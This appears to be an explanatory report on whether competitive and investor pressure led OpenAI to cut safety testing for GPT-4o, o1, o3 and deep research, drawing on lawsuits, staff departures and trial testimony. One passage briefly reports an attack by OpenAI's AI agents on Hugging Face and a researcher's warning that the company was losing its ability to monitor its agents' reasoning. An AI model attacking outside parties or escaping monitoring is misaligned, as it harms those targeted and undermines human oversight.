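The short testing window did harm even if the later tests were flawed. With a few more weeks, the researcher could have reported the high score before the launch, and OpenAI could have checked the test for flaws, repeated it, or fallen back on the earlier version of the model. Instead, OpenAI had to interpret the result when the public was already using GPT-4o and withdrawing it would have been expensive and embarrassing. That gave the company a strong incentive to conclude that the test was wrong.

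### o1 and the search for investors

The complaints about o1 were more about who decided that the model was ready than about the number of testing days, which Kahn and colleagues don't give. A source told them that Altman pushed to release o1 as a product almost immediately after it was trained. Some employees thought it was too inconsistent and not safe enough. Many teams under Murati believed that o1 wasn't ready and that nobody had really turned it into a product. The source said that their objections did not prevail.

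OpenAI had also not finished work that it normally completes before a launch. In October, several weeks after the release, the team that adjusts models after their main training was still refining o1, including its safety. Users could expect further changes because OpenAI had released only a less capable "preview" and a "mini" version for mathematics and coding, but a preview can be misused like any other model.

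When several senior staff left OpenAI in September, co-founder Wojciech Zaremba wrote on X that he and the research executive Barret Zoph had once had a "fierce conflict" over o1. He was referring to computing power for the project at an earlier stage, so his post isn't evidence that OpenAI's leaders argued about o1's safety.

OpenAI responded through Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, who both sat on its board's safety and security committee. They said the company had evaluated o1 rigorously and delivered it safely. The committee was responsible for overseeing this work, so they were in a position to know, but they were also partly vouching for their own oversight. Their statement doesn't address whether Altman overruled staff who wanted to wait.

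Kahn and colleagues' source said Altman wanted a quick release largely because of potential investors. OpenAI was trying to raise as much as $7 billion at a valuation of $150 billion, while reportedly losing billions of dollars on staff and computing power. Investors could also influence how the company was organised. A source told Axios that OpenAI had promised to return their money if it did not complete its conversion to a for-profit business within two years.

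Investor pressure alone doesn't explain the rush, because it depended on OpenAI having competitors. According to the source, Altman wanted to show investors that OpenAI still had more capable models than its rivals. People who invest in a company at a $150 billion valuation are betting that it will stay ahead, and they can judge this only by comparing its models with everyone else's. If no rival had been close, o1 would have looked just as impressive in November as in September. But several companies were working on better models, and one of them might have released something similar by November, leaving OpenAI with less to show.

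Altman could have demonstrated o1 to investors in private, which would have put no users at risk. Kahn and colleagues don't explain why he didn't limit himself to that. One plausible reason is that customers and outside researchers can test a publicly released model against others, and investors may trust their verdict more than a demonstration by the company asking for money. OpenAI also compared its models with competitors' when it defended o1 publicly, with a spokesperson telling Axios that the company was proud to release "the most capable and safest models in the industry".

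The source didn't name the rivals that Altman wanted to beat with o1. Kahn and colleagues mention Google, Meta and Amazon elsewhere as companies racing to dominate the technology, but don't connect any of them with the September date. They do name Google and its conference in their account of GPT-4o, and also describe pressure to prove OpenAI's leadership to investors. These two pressures could easily have reinforced each other in May, since an investor who saw Google take the lead at its conference might have offered OpenAI less.

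Requiring all the leading American companies to test their models for a longer minimum period would have relieved only part of the pressure to rush o1. OpenAI could have delayed the release with less fear that Google would overtake it, but it would still have needed money, and a new model helps to raise money even when no competitor is about to release one.

The evidence about o1 is also weaker. Kahn and colleagues cite only one source for Altman's motive, and o1's release date, unlike GPT-4o's, does not independently support the explanation.

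### GPT-4o's launch date in court

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The family's claims include wrongful death, product liability and negligence. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that they accused Altman of moving up GPT-4o's launch deadline to compete with Google, which they said "made proper safety testing impossible".

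The family's lawyers later detailed this allegation in their *First Amended Complaint* (Edelson, Wade-Scott and colleagues, 2025). They allege that Altman learned in the spring of 2024 that Google would unveil a new Gemini model on 14 May, and that he moved GPT-4o's release to 13 May, although OpenAI had planned it for later in the year. To meet the new date, they say, OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. They also allege that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who asked for more time for red-teaming. Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, told Time that "they wanted to beat Google Gemini."

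The lawyers also blame investors. They are suing up to ten unidentified people or firms that had invested in OpenAI, alleging that these investors pressed the company to release GPT-4o sooner for financial or competitive reasons, knowing that it would have to cut its safety tests short. The lawyers intend to name the investors once they identify them.

Some of these claims go well beyond the press reports. Neither the Post nor Kahn and colleagues reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in the year or to test it for months. Kahn and colleagues' source said that Murati refused the extra time, while the lawyers say Altman did. Both could be true if Murati was passing on his decision. If the lawyers can prove that OpenAI brought the launch forward by months, they will have settled the most important open question, which is how much testing time OpenAI cut because of competition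 with Google.

Other parts of the complaint add no new evidence about GPT-4o's week of testing. The lawyers attribute the one-week figure to "reports" and quote the same anonymous remark about the launch party that the Post had published. They also write that employees "reported being 'dismayed'" by the treatment of the safety protocol, but "dismayed" was the Post reporters' own word.

It is also uncertain whether more testing would have protected Adam. The lawyers argue that the rush left OpenAI too little time to work out its Model Spec, the rules for how ChatGPT should behave. They say the resulting rules were contradictory because ChatGPT had to refuse requests about self-harm, but also had to assume good intentions and could not ask users to clarify what they meant. The argument is plausible, since testing rules on many realistic conversations tends to reveal such conflicts.

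But the week that the Post described was for testing catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, which has little to do with how a chatbot talks to a teenager in distress. OpenAI could have doubled that week without learning anything about such conversations. The lawyers also infer from the system card for GPT-5, a later model, that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o mostly with single questions. GPT-4o scored 100 per cent in the self-harm instructions category on that kind of test, but only 73.5 per cent when OpenAI later tested it in longer conversations. If the lawyers are right, OpenAI used the wrong test, and it might have done so even if it had spent months on testing.

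The amended complaint also describes decisions that have little to do with haste. The lawyers say that five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm with one to continue them, because it wanted users to spend more time with ChatGPT. They say it loosened its rules again in February 2025, nine months after the conference. If OpenAI made these changes to keep users engaged, the shortened tests were not the reason for them, though competition may still have been the underlying one.

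Lawyers in later cases have repeated the allegation that OpenAI rushed, but they don't always name Google. In June 2026, the opening summary in Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) attributed the rush to "competition from other AI companies". The summary in Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) added that OpenAI feared it was falling behind. Tech Justice Law Project also represents the Raines, who named Google. The vaguer wording may be safer in court, since the families have to show that the product was defective or that OpenAI was careless, and neither depends on which company OpenAI was trying to beat.

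On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks harmful content and how easily users can reach emergency services. The company wrote that its priority was to make sure ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). It also acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and the Raines' lawyers now quote that passage against it. OpenAI had already responded to the charge about timing in 2024, when it said that only its own safety and readiness processes determined its release dates.

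No court decision so far has established why OpenAI launched GPT-4o when it did. In late January 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', for the early stages of the proceedings, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In April, a federal judge let a separate case about a man who killed his mother and himself go ahead. OpenAI had failed to have the state proceedings replace that case, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) indicates. Both rulings concern where and how the cases proceed, so they don't support either side's account of the launch.

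*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The families' cases were still before the San Francisco court on 1 December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. The coordinated cases will share discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other. OpenAI's internal messages from the spring of 2024 could show whether it had a later launch date before it learned of Google's plans, and who refused to return to that date.

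## What departing OpenAI staff said about the cause

Anonymous sources told Fortune that OpenAI had timed GPT-4o to upstage Google. Most of the former staff who criticised the company under their own names blamed OpenAI's own priorities, especially its growing interest in products, and a few blamed pressures on the whole industry. None of those who resigned blamed Google or a Chinese company for hurried testing when they explained why they left.

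### Leike and "shiny products"

Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The team's task was to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people. Both resigned in the week OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and the company then disbanded the team and spread its work across other groups.

Leike wrote in a thread on X explaining his departure that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research. He wanted OpenAI to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including security, monitoring and preparedness. He also wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" over the past years, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

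Leike said that OpenAI had put products first, but he didn't say why and named no competitor. Readers can easily take his remark as a complaint about the race between AI companies, partly because the Axios reporter wrote in the same article that OpenAI "races to keep ahead of competitors". But a company without close rivals might also put products first, because they bring in money. Leike was describing a problem that had lasted for years, so he can't have meant only the weeks before Google's conference.

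Leike said little about testing either. A different team, Preparedness, had tested GPT-4o, and its representative told The Washington Post that it had the full support of top executives, according to the Sun Journal reprint. Both men could be right, because OpenAI needed the Preparedness tests to launch a product, while Superalignment's research would be useful only with later models and so was easier to neglect when computing power was short. Leike was in a good position to see how OpenAI divided its resources, but he didn't say in his thread how long testers had with any model.

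Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied on X that Saturday. They wrote that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They said they weren't sure when future models would meet the company's safety bar for release, and that it was fine if this delayed them. OpenAI had launched GPT-4o five days earlier, on a date Murati had reportedly refused to move, but their reply was about later models. In the passages Axios quoted, they didn't address Leike's complaint about computing power.

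Altman and his colleagues also had a safety argument for releasing products early. According to Axios, they had decided that the best way to reach a safe future was to get the technology to many people, who would get used to it and quickly expose its flaws. People who believe this can launch early without feeling that they have put safety second. The argument is stronger for flaws that users will notice, such as wrong answers, than for dangerous abilities, which only a few people would look for and those people would have no reason to report.

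### Saunders on shipping dates

William Saunders was a member of OpenAI's technical staff for three years, on the alignment team that later became Superalignment, and resigned in February 2024. In a podcast interview quoted by The Washington Post, he said OpenAI's safety work was repeatedly "rushed and not very solid" because a product had to ship on time. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth* that Saunders also told the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz he had not wanted to end up working for "the Titanic of AI".

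On 17 September 2024, five days after OpenAI released o1, Saunders testified to a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had pioneered aspects of testing for dangerous abilities but had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). He said o1 was the first OpenAI system to show steps towards a biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. Developers who didn't test rigorously, he said, might miss an ability like that.

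Saunders left before OpenAI tested GPT-4o or o1, so he could not have seen either rush from the inside. His three years at the company included the launch of GPT-4, on which OpenAI says it did six months of safety work. If his description is accurate, OpenAI was already rushing some safety work in the period that critics now describe as careful. But he didn't say in his testimony which releases he meant or how many days testers had, so nobody can check his account against particular launches.

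In the podcast, he blamed the shipping date, which explains why a team hurried but not why managers chose that date. He told the senators that "the incentives to prioritize rapid development apply to the entire industry". He did not say what those incentives were, though he mentioned that companies were raising billions of dollars to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most jobs people can do.

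Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, was more explicit at the same hearing. She gave the senators a sarcastic version of AI companies' common argument that the science is too young for regulation. In her version, the companies promise to be extra safe while "profit incentives and unrelenting market pressure to move faster than our competitors" drive their decisions, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024). She also spoke of pressure to raise money from investors, as quoted in *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety*. She didn't name the competitors in her opening statement.

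Saunders and Toner both asked for rules that would apply to every company. Saunders wanted developers to undergo outside testing before and after a release and share the results. His proposal follows from his view that the whole industry has a reason to hurry. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, but a common rule would slow them all. A new chief executive might be enough if the only problem were OpenAI's focus on products.

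### Krueger, Kokotajlo and Brundage

Other well-known departures are weaker evidence about rushed testing than press coverage might suggest, because these people mostly gave other reasons for leaving.

Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, resigned on 14 May 2024, the day after the GPT-4o launch, and announced it on X eight days later. Business Insider's *Another OpenAI employee announced she quit over safety concerns* (2024) quotes her as saying that she decided to resign hours before she heard that Leike and Sutskever were leaving. She shared their concerns and also wanted better decision-making, accountability, documentation and enforcement of policies, more care in how OpenAI used its own technology, and more work to limit its effects on inequality, rights and the environment.

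Krueger did not connect her resignation with the launch in those posts, although the date might suggest a link. A company with poor documentation and weak enforcement may well test its models badly, but it may also have those faults when it has plenty of time. She also wrote that "tech companies in general" can disempower their critics by sowing division among them. Fortune (2024) took this as a suggestion that OpenAI was doing so, which is a reasonable guess but goes further than what she wrote.

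Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said he left after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", a prediction about how the company would act with a much more powerful system. His best-known claim about safety reviews concerns Microsoft's Bing test in India.

In August 2024 Kokotajlo and Saunders urged California to pass SB 1047, an AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed, and cited Anthropic, one of OpenAI's rivals, as a good example (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024). They wrote that Anthropic had raised specific concerns, asked for changes and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial, while OpenAI had chosen to "fearmonger and offer excuses". They disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic requested. The two companies compete in the same market but responded differently to the bill, which suggests that competition leaves executives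 some choice about how they behave.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, left in October 2024 after more than six years, and the company dissolved his team. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, he added that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree, and that whether the labs and the world were on course to be ready in time was a separate question.

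Brundage said he was leaving because he could have more impact, publish more freely and be more independent outside the company. OpenAI had offered to support his new work. Obsolete suspected that the company's plan to become a for-profit business influenced the timing. Brundage didn't say this himself, but the suspicion has some basis because he had worried about OpenAI's first for-profit arm in 2019, though he later came round to it. His warning was about how prepared all the leading companies are for future systems, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI shortened the tests for o1.

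### Sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now competes with it through xAI, sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. Former insiders had to answer questions about safety reviews under oath when a federal court in Oakland heard the case in the spring of 2026.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the most specific evidence. In a recorded deposition, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the internal board that reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). Murati heard the claim herself and was senior enough to know how reviews were supposed to work, but the exchange doesn't settle whether the model went out without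 a review, or why Altman would have wanted to skip one.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to Piedmont Exedra. He was an expert on how nonprofits should behave, and Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour. His opinion assumed that Molo's claim was true, so it isn't evidence for that claim.

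Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and left at the end of 2024, testified that people commonly talked about AGI and safety when she arrived, but that the company had become "more like a product-focused organization". She had belonged to Brundage's AGI readiness team, and told colleagues in her farewell message that she was unsettled by changes over the previous year, Futurism reported.

Campbell's example of a failed safety process was the Bing test in India. She did not think the model itself had posed a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI to establish reliable habits before the technology became more powerful, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. This is a sensible reason to object to a skipped review even when no harm follows, but it doesn't show that the review was skipped because of competition.

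OpenAI's lawyers tried to show that making products and pursuing the mission were compatible. According to TechCrunch, Campbell conceded under cross-examination that building AGI probably required significant funding. Piedmont Exedra reported a narrower concession, that commercial products needed large amounts of computing power but the mission did not necessarily. The difference matters for her complaint about products, because selling them is part of the plan if OpenAI can only fulfil its mission by building AGI and AGI costs billions. But if the mission is to make sure that AI benefits people, whoever builds it, OpenAI could pursue much of it with research and far less money.

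Altman testified that OpenAI could only raise the money it needed by moving to a for-profit structure, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). This makes money a cause of the company's turn towards products. A source who described o1's release to Fortune also gave money as a cause. But a company that needs money doesn't have to skip a safety review, and Altman could have raised it while giving testers longer.

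The lawyers also got Campbell to say that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. The comparison helps OpenAI against Musk in particular, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI tested its models well enough, since both companies could fall short.

Tasha McCauley, a board member from 2018 to 2023, testified that OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", but that this depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. TechCrunch reported that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT, and McCauley and her colleagues came to doubt what he told them. A board that doesn't know about a launch can't resist pressure from investors or competitors, so her account helps explain why nobody stopped a hurried release, whatever the reason for the hurry.

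OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly Musk's attempt to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk did stand to gain if the court restrained OpenAI, which is a good reason to distrust his lawyers' choice of witnesses and questions but a weaker reason to distrust Murati. CNA's *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reported that she also told the court she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 because she feared the company would fall apart.

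### Fear of foreign theft

Saunders mentioned foreign countries in his written testimony because he was worried about theft. He called AGI a valuable target for "foreign adversaries of the United States" and said OpenAI had not made its internal security a priority. He said there were long periods when hundreds of engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

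OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. Zvi's *OpenAI #8* summarizes a podcast interview in which Aschenbrenner connected his dismissal to an internal memo he had written about security and to his refusal to sign the employees' letter demanding the board's resignation. Zvi warned that this was only Aschenbrenner's side of the story and noted that OpenAI had not responded to it after more than a week.

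People can use the fear of theft to argue for or against a faster release. A company whose models are easy to steal gains little from beating a foreign rival by a few weeks, because the rival can take the finished product. But someone who thinks foreign competitors are close behind, with or without stolen models, may feel that American companies don't have time for long tests. Saunders wanted better security and more testing, and did not argue that the threat justified a faster release.

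People who leave over safety are a poor sample for judging how many OpenAI employees worried about China. An employee who believed that Chinese competition forced the company to hurry would have had less reason to resign in protest, and might have been content to stay and help.

### What insiders risked by speaking

In June 2024 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including Saunders, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the companies knew far more than the public about the risks of their models and had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They said confidentiality agreements stopped employees from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies themselves. They also wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough, because these cover illegal acts and many AI risks are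 not yet regulated.

They asked the companies for four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no withholding of money that critics have already earned;
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- freedom to raise concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected;
- no retaliation against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

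The signatories named no company or country as a source of pressure. They were explaining why employees needed protection, so they had little reason to discuss what caused a rush. US senators later raised similar points in a letter to OpenAI published by the Office of Senator Schatz, asking how the company handled whistleblowers and whether it would let government agencies test its next major model before release.

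Confidentiality may explain why so many public statements are vague. A former employee can write that safety came second to products without revealing anything secret, but he would have to disclose a confidential discussion to say that executives moved a launch date after hearing about a competitor's plans. Fortune's anonymous sources could take that risk more easily. Leike's failure to name Google is therefore poor evidence that Google played no part in OpenAI's decisions.

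OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 revived the argument about retaliation. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak had worked on the investigation of that summer's attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a software company. Both said OpenAI had told them it objected to how they dealt with outside safety organisations, and Korbak said it had complained specifically about his contacts with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed OpenAI had really fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing its ability to monitor what its agents were thinking.

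The third, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT staff to remove her access afterwards. Wang also coined the word "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced systems until safety work catches up. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies used the word in an open letter in July, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Like Saunders, they asked for a remedy that would apply across companies.

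OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. It said an internal investigation had found that all three broke clear policies on sensitive information, in "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what they had described in their letter, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It also said it agreed with their recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Neither side has published enough to show who is right. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who watched the dismissals may decide that speaking to outside testers is dangerous.

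### Which of these witnesses to believe

The departing critics mostly worked in safety research and policy, so they could see which projects got staff and computing power, but probably not how executives chose a launch date. The leaders of OpenAI's release testing have been less outspoken. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, the first head of Preparedness, to other work in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the role in the spring of 2025 and announced that he had become an "intern" on a healthcare team, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. These leaders may have been satisfied with the tests, or may have had more to lose by complaining while they still worked at OpenAI.

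Some former staff moved to competitors. Leike joined Anthropic soon after he resigned. John Schulman, who led alignment work at OpenAI, went to Anthropic and then to Thinking Machines, which Murati founded. Lilian Weng, a safety lead, also joined Thinking Machines. People at rival companies benefit if customers and recruits think OpenAI is careless. They also have some reason to blame OpenAI's culture and say less about competition, because their new employers are part of that competition. Leike's thread is less suspect than Murati's deposition because he described his own team's troubles within days of leaving, while she testified after starting a rival company.

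Hindsight is a bigger problem for the trial testimony than for the resignation statements. Campbell was recalling a period that began nearly five years earlier. By the time she testified, people had learned from lawsuits and investigations what to look for. Her 2024 farewell message shows that she was uneasy at the time, but she may still have misremembered the details.

The named witnesses make a good case that OpenAI increasingly favoured products over safety research, because people from different teams described the same change at different times. Their evidence that competition in general caused the change is weaker and comes mainly from Saunders and Toner. The anonymous accounts of GPT-4o remain the better source on the role of any particular rival.

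| Person | Role at OpenAI and departure | Main complaint or reason | Rival blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Co-leader of Superalignment; May 2024 | Products came before safety | None |
| William Saunders | Technical staff; February 2024 | Shipping dates; incentives across the industry | None |
| Gretchen Krueger | Policy researcher; May 2024 | Weak accountability, documentation and enforcement | None |
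| Daniel Kokotajlo | Policy staff; 2024 | Lost confidence in how OpenAI would handle AGI | None |
| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser for AGI readiness; October 2024 | Wanted independence; no leading company was ready | None singled out |
| Rosie Campbell | AGI readiness team; end of 2024 | A shift from research to products | None |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer; September 2024 | A false statement by Altman about a safety review | None |

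## OpenAI's reasoning models and DeepSeek in early 2025

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. No earlier case links a Chinese competitor so directly to a faster American launch. But Altman was talking about release dates, not safety testing. The best evidence of shortened testing concerns o3, which OpenAI released almost three months after R1. By then OpenAI was also under pressure from new American models.

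### Altman's promise

R1 worked through problems step by step, as OpenAI's o1 did, and anyone could download it for free. DeepSeek reported that it had trained the model for a fraction of o1's cost. Its app became the top free app in Apple's App Store the following weekend. On Monday 27 January, some technology and energy shares fell sharply, according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025).

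Altman replied on X that night. He called R1 impressive, especially for its price, and said OpenAI would "obviously deliver much better models". He also called it "legit invigorating to have a new competitor" and added, "we will pull up some releases", as quoted in The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. The Standard, in *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI*, interpreted this to mean OpenAI would accelerate some upcoming products.

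Altman then played the change down, writing that OpenAI was "mostly" excited to carry on with its research roadmap, according to Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*. He also had reasons to promise faster releases whether or not he moved any dates. Investors had just seen a cheap Chinese model unsettle the stock market, and OpenAI raised $40 billion about two months later.

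Altman did not say which releases he meant. The technology site BGR guessed that they involved o3. OpenAI had already shown o3 on 20 December 2024, a month before R1. Simon Willison, a programmer who live-blogged the event, reported that o3 scored up to 87.5 per cent on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, compared with o1's best score of 32 per cent. DeepSeek therefore did not cause OpenAI to build o3, though it could have affected the release date.

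Altman did not mention testing either. A company can launch sooner by cutting tests short, but it can also do so without taking time from its testers, for example by releasing a finished model it was saving for a later event. His post is good evidence that DeepSeek influenced OpenAI's schedule, but only someone who knows about the tests could say whether safety work suffered.

### o3-mini and deep research

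OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper reasoning model, on 31 January, four days after Altman's post. OpenAI had already planned the release in December, when Altman presented the o3 models and said that o3-mini would come out around the end of January and o3 shortly afterwards. DeepSeek's R1 probably changed o3-mini's date by a few days at most.

DeepSeek is unlikely to have caused the gap in o3-mini's testing. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had promised fine-tuning tests, but that the only biological result from one in o3-mini's safety report was for GPT-4o, an older model. Results for o1 were also missing, and OpenAI had released o1 before DeepSeek released R1, so the gap already existed. Competition from DeepSeek may still have discouraged OpenAI from filling it.

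Deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes a long report on what it finds, is a better candidate for a release that OpenAI brought forward. OpenAI launched it on 2 February, six days after Altman's post, but didn't publish its system card until 25 February, more than three weeks later. The delay suggests that the launch came before all the work around it was ready, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI cut the tests or finished them and was slow to write them up.

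The delay mattered because OpenAI warned in the card that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". Customers had been using deep research for three weeks before the public could read this. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, OpenAI promised to "continue" publishing its findings with each frontier model release and listed deep research among its past examples, without mentioning that this card had come late.

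Competition from DeepSeek may well have led OpenAI to release deep research sooner, since the dates fit and Altman had announced that something would come early. But the case rests on the order of events. It lacks insider accounts like those about GPT-4o, in which people from the company described how long the tests took and why nobody could move the release date.

### What DeepSeek changed at Meta and OpenAI

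Axios reported that DeepSeek's announcement had "alarmed the likes of Meta". Meta's Llama models were the leading American models that anyone could download, and DeepSeek was now giving away a strong competitor.

On 1 April, Goldman (2025) wrote in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* that Meta was set to release Llama 4 at the end of the month. Meta released the first Llama 4 models on 5 April. Meta may have hurried, or the expected date may have been wrong. Goldman did not discuss Llama 4's safety tests, and alarm among Meta's executives is not evidence that they shortened the tests. Executives who fear that a competitor has a better model may also delay their own to improve it.

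DeepSeek's effect on OpenAI's product plans is easier to document. On 31 March Altman announced that OpenAI would release a downloadable model within several months, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. He had admitted in January that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead and that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models.

Even so, industry insiders told Goldman that DeepSeek was only part of the explanation. Businesses wanted models they could run on their own machines and adapt to their needs. Naveen Rao, a vice president at the software company Databricks, did not see the decision as a big reaction to DeepSeek. He thought OpenAI would have to take on Meta if it wanted influence among open-source developers. Altman seemed to have Meta in mind too, since he mocked a restriction in Meta's Llama licence when he promoted the plan.

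Goldman mentioned indications that DeepSeek had used answers from o1 to start training R1's reasoning. If so, releasing an OpenAI model earlier also gives a competitor new material to learn from sooner, which is an argument against hurrying to beat DeepSeek.

### The Financial Times report on o3

On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) describes them as OpenAI staff or outside testers. They said that the tests had become less thorough and that they had less time and fewer resources. Eight sources are stronger evidence than the single source behind the account of o1, particularly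 if they included both staff and outside testers.

Windows Central quotes a person testing o3 who said that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology was less important, "but because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". The tester hoped this would not prove "a catastrophic misstep" but called it reckless. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester making the same complaint: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." City AM may have quoted a second person or reworded the first tester's words.

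In the quoted remarks, the tester blamed demand and named no competitor. Demand can make a company hurry even without rivals, because every week of delay costs it sales. Rivals make delay more expensive, since impatient customers can go elsewhere. Architecture & Governance's *Safety Versus Profits* nevertheless introduces the quotation as a description of an arms race.

The Decoder and City AM both name Meta, Google and xAI as the companies OpenAI was trying to keep up with or stay ahead of. The names probably come from the Financial Times, since two separate summaries list the same three. Several other retellings mention DeepSeek. City AM also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, saying the companies are "all in a rush", but he was describing the whole industry and had not seen the o3 tests from the inside.

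Pressure from American competitors fits the timing of o3's release better than pressure from DeepSeek does. *OpenAI debuts new 'reasoning' models and coding agent* (Kahn, 2025) reports that in February Anthropic became the first company to offer a model that could either answer quickly or reason step by step. In March Google introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro, which beat o3-mini on many benchmarks. Meta released Llama 4 eleven days before o3 came out.

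Kahn also names DeepSeek as a source of pressure. R1 imitated the kind of reasoning that OpenAI was selling, and many businesses had begun to favour models they could download. This plausibly explains why OpenAI wanted to prove itself in April, but Kahn was writing about the company's market position and didn't discuss how long o3 was tested.

DeepSeek was probably not the main reason for o3's release date, since the model came out later than OpenAI had originally planned. In December Altman had planned to release o3 shortly after o3-mini, but it came out on 16 April, eleven weeks after he promised to bring releases forward. Its testers could still have been short of time, because a model delayed for months can have a hurried final week once managers settle on a date.

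### OpenAI's defence of its tests

In its reply to the Financial Times, OpenAI cited automation, and Johannes Heidecke said the company had balanced speed with thoroughness. OpenAI also defended the missing fine-tuning tests, The Decoder reports, arguing that nobody had set a standard for such work and that it followed best practices and documented them openly. But OpenAI had itself committed to these tests, so the lack of a common standard doesn't explain why it left them out for its newer models.

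Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI attributed its faster testing to its own technical progress rather than to competitors. It said advances in reasoning allowed it to improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests had to keep up. It added that it had built a growing set of automated tests and would continue expert-led "deep dives", partly to check that the automated tests measured the right things.

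This account reasonably explains why six months of testing for every model had become impractical, but it leaves out that OpenAI chooses how often to release an improved model. Better training methods made frequent releases possible, but the company could have released every second improvement and tested each for twice as long. Its reasons for not doing so were probably commercial, which would make customers, investors and rivals part of the explanation again.

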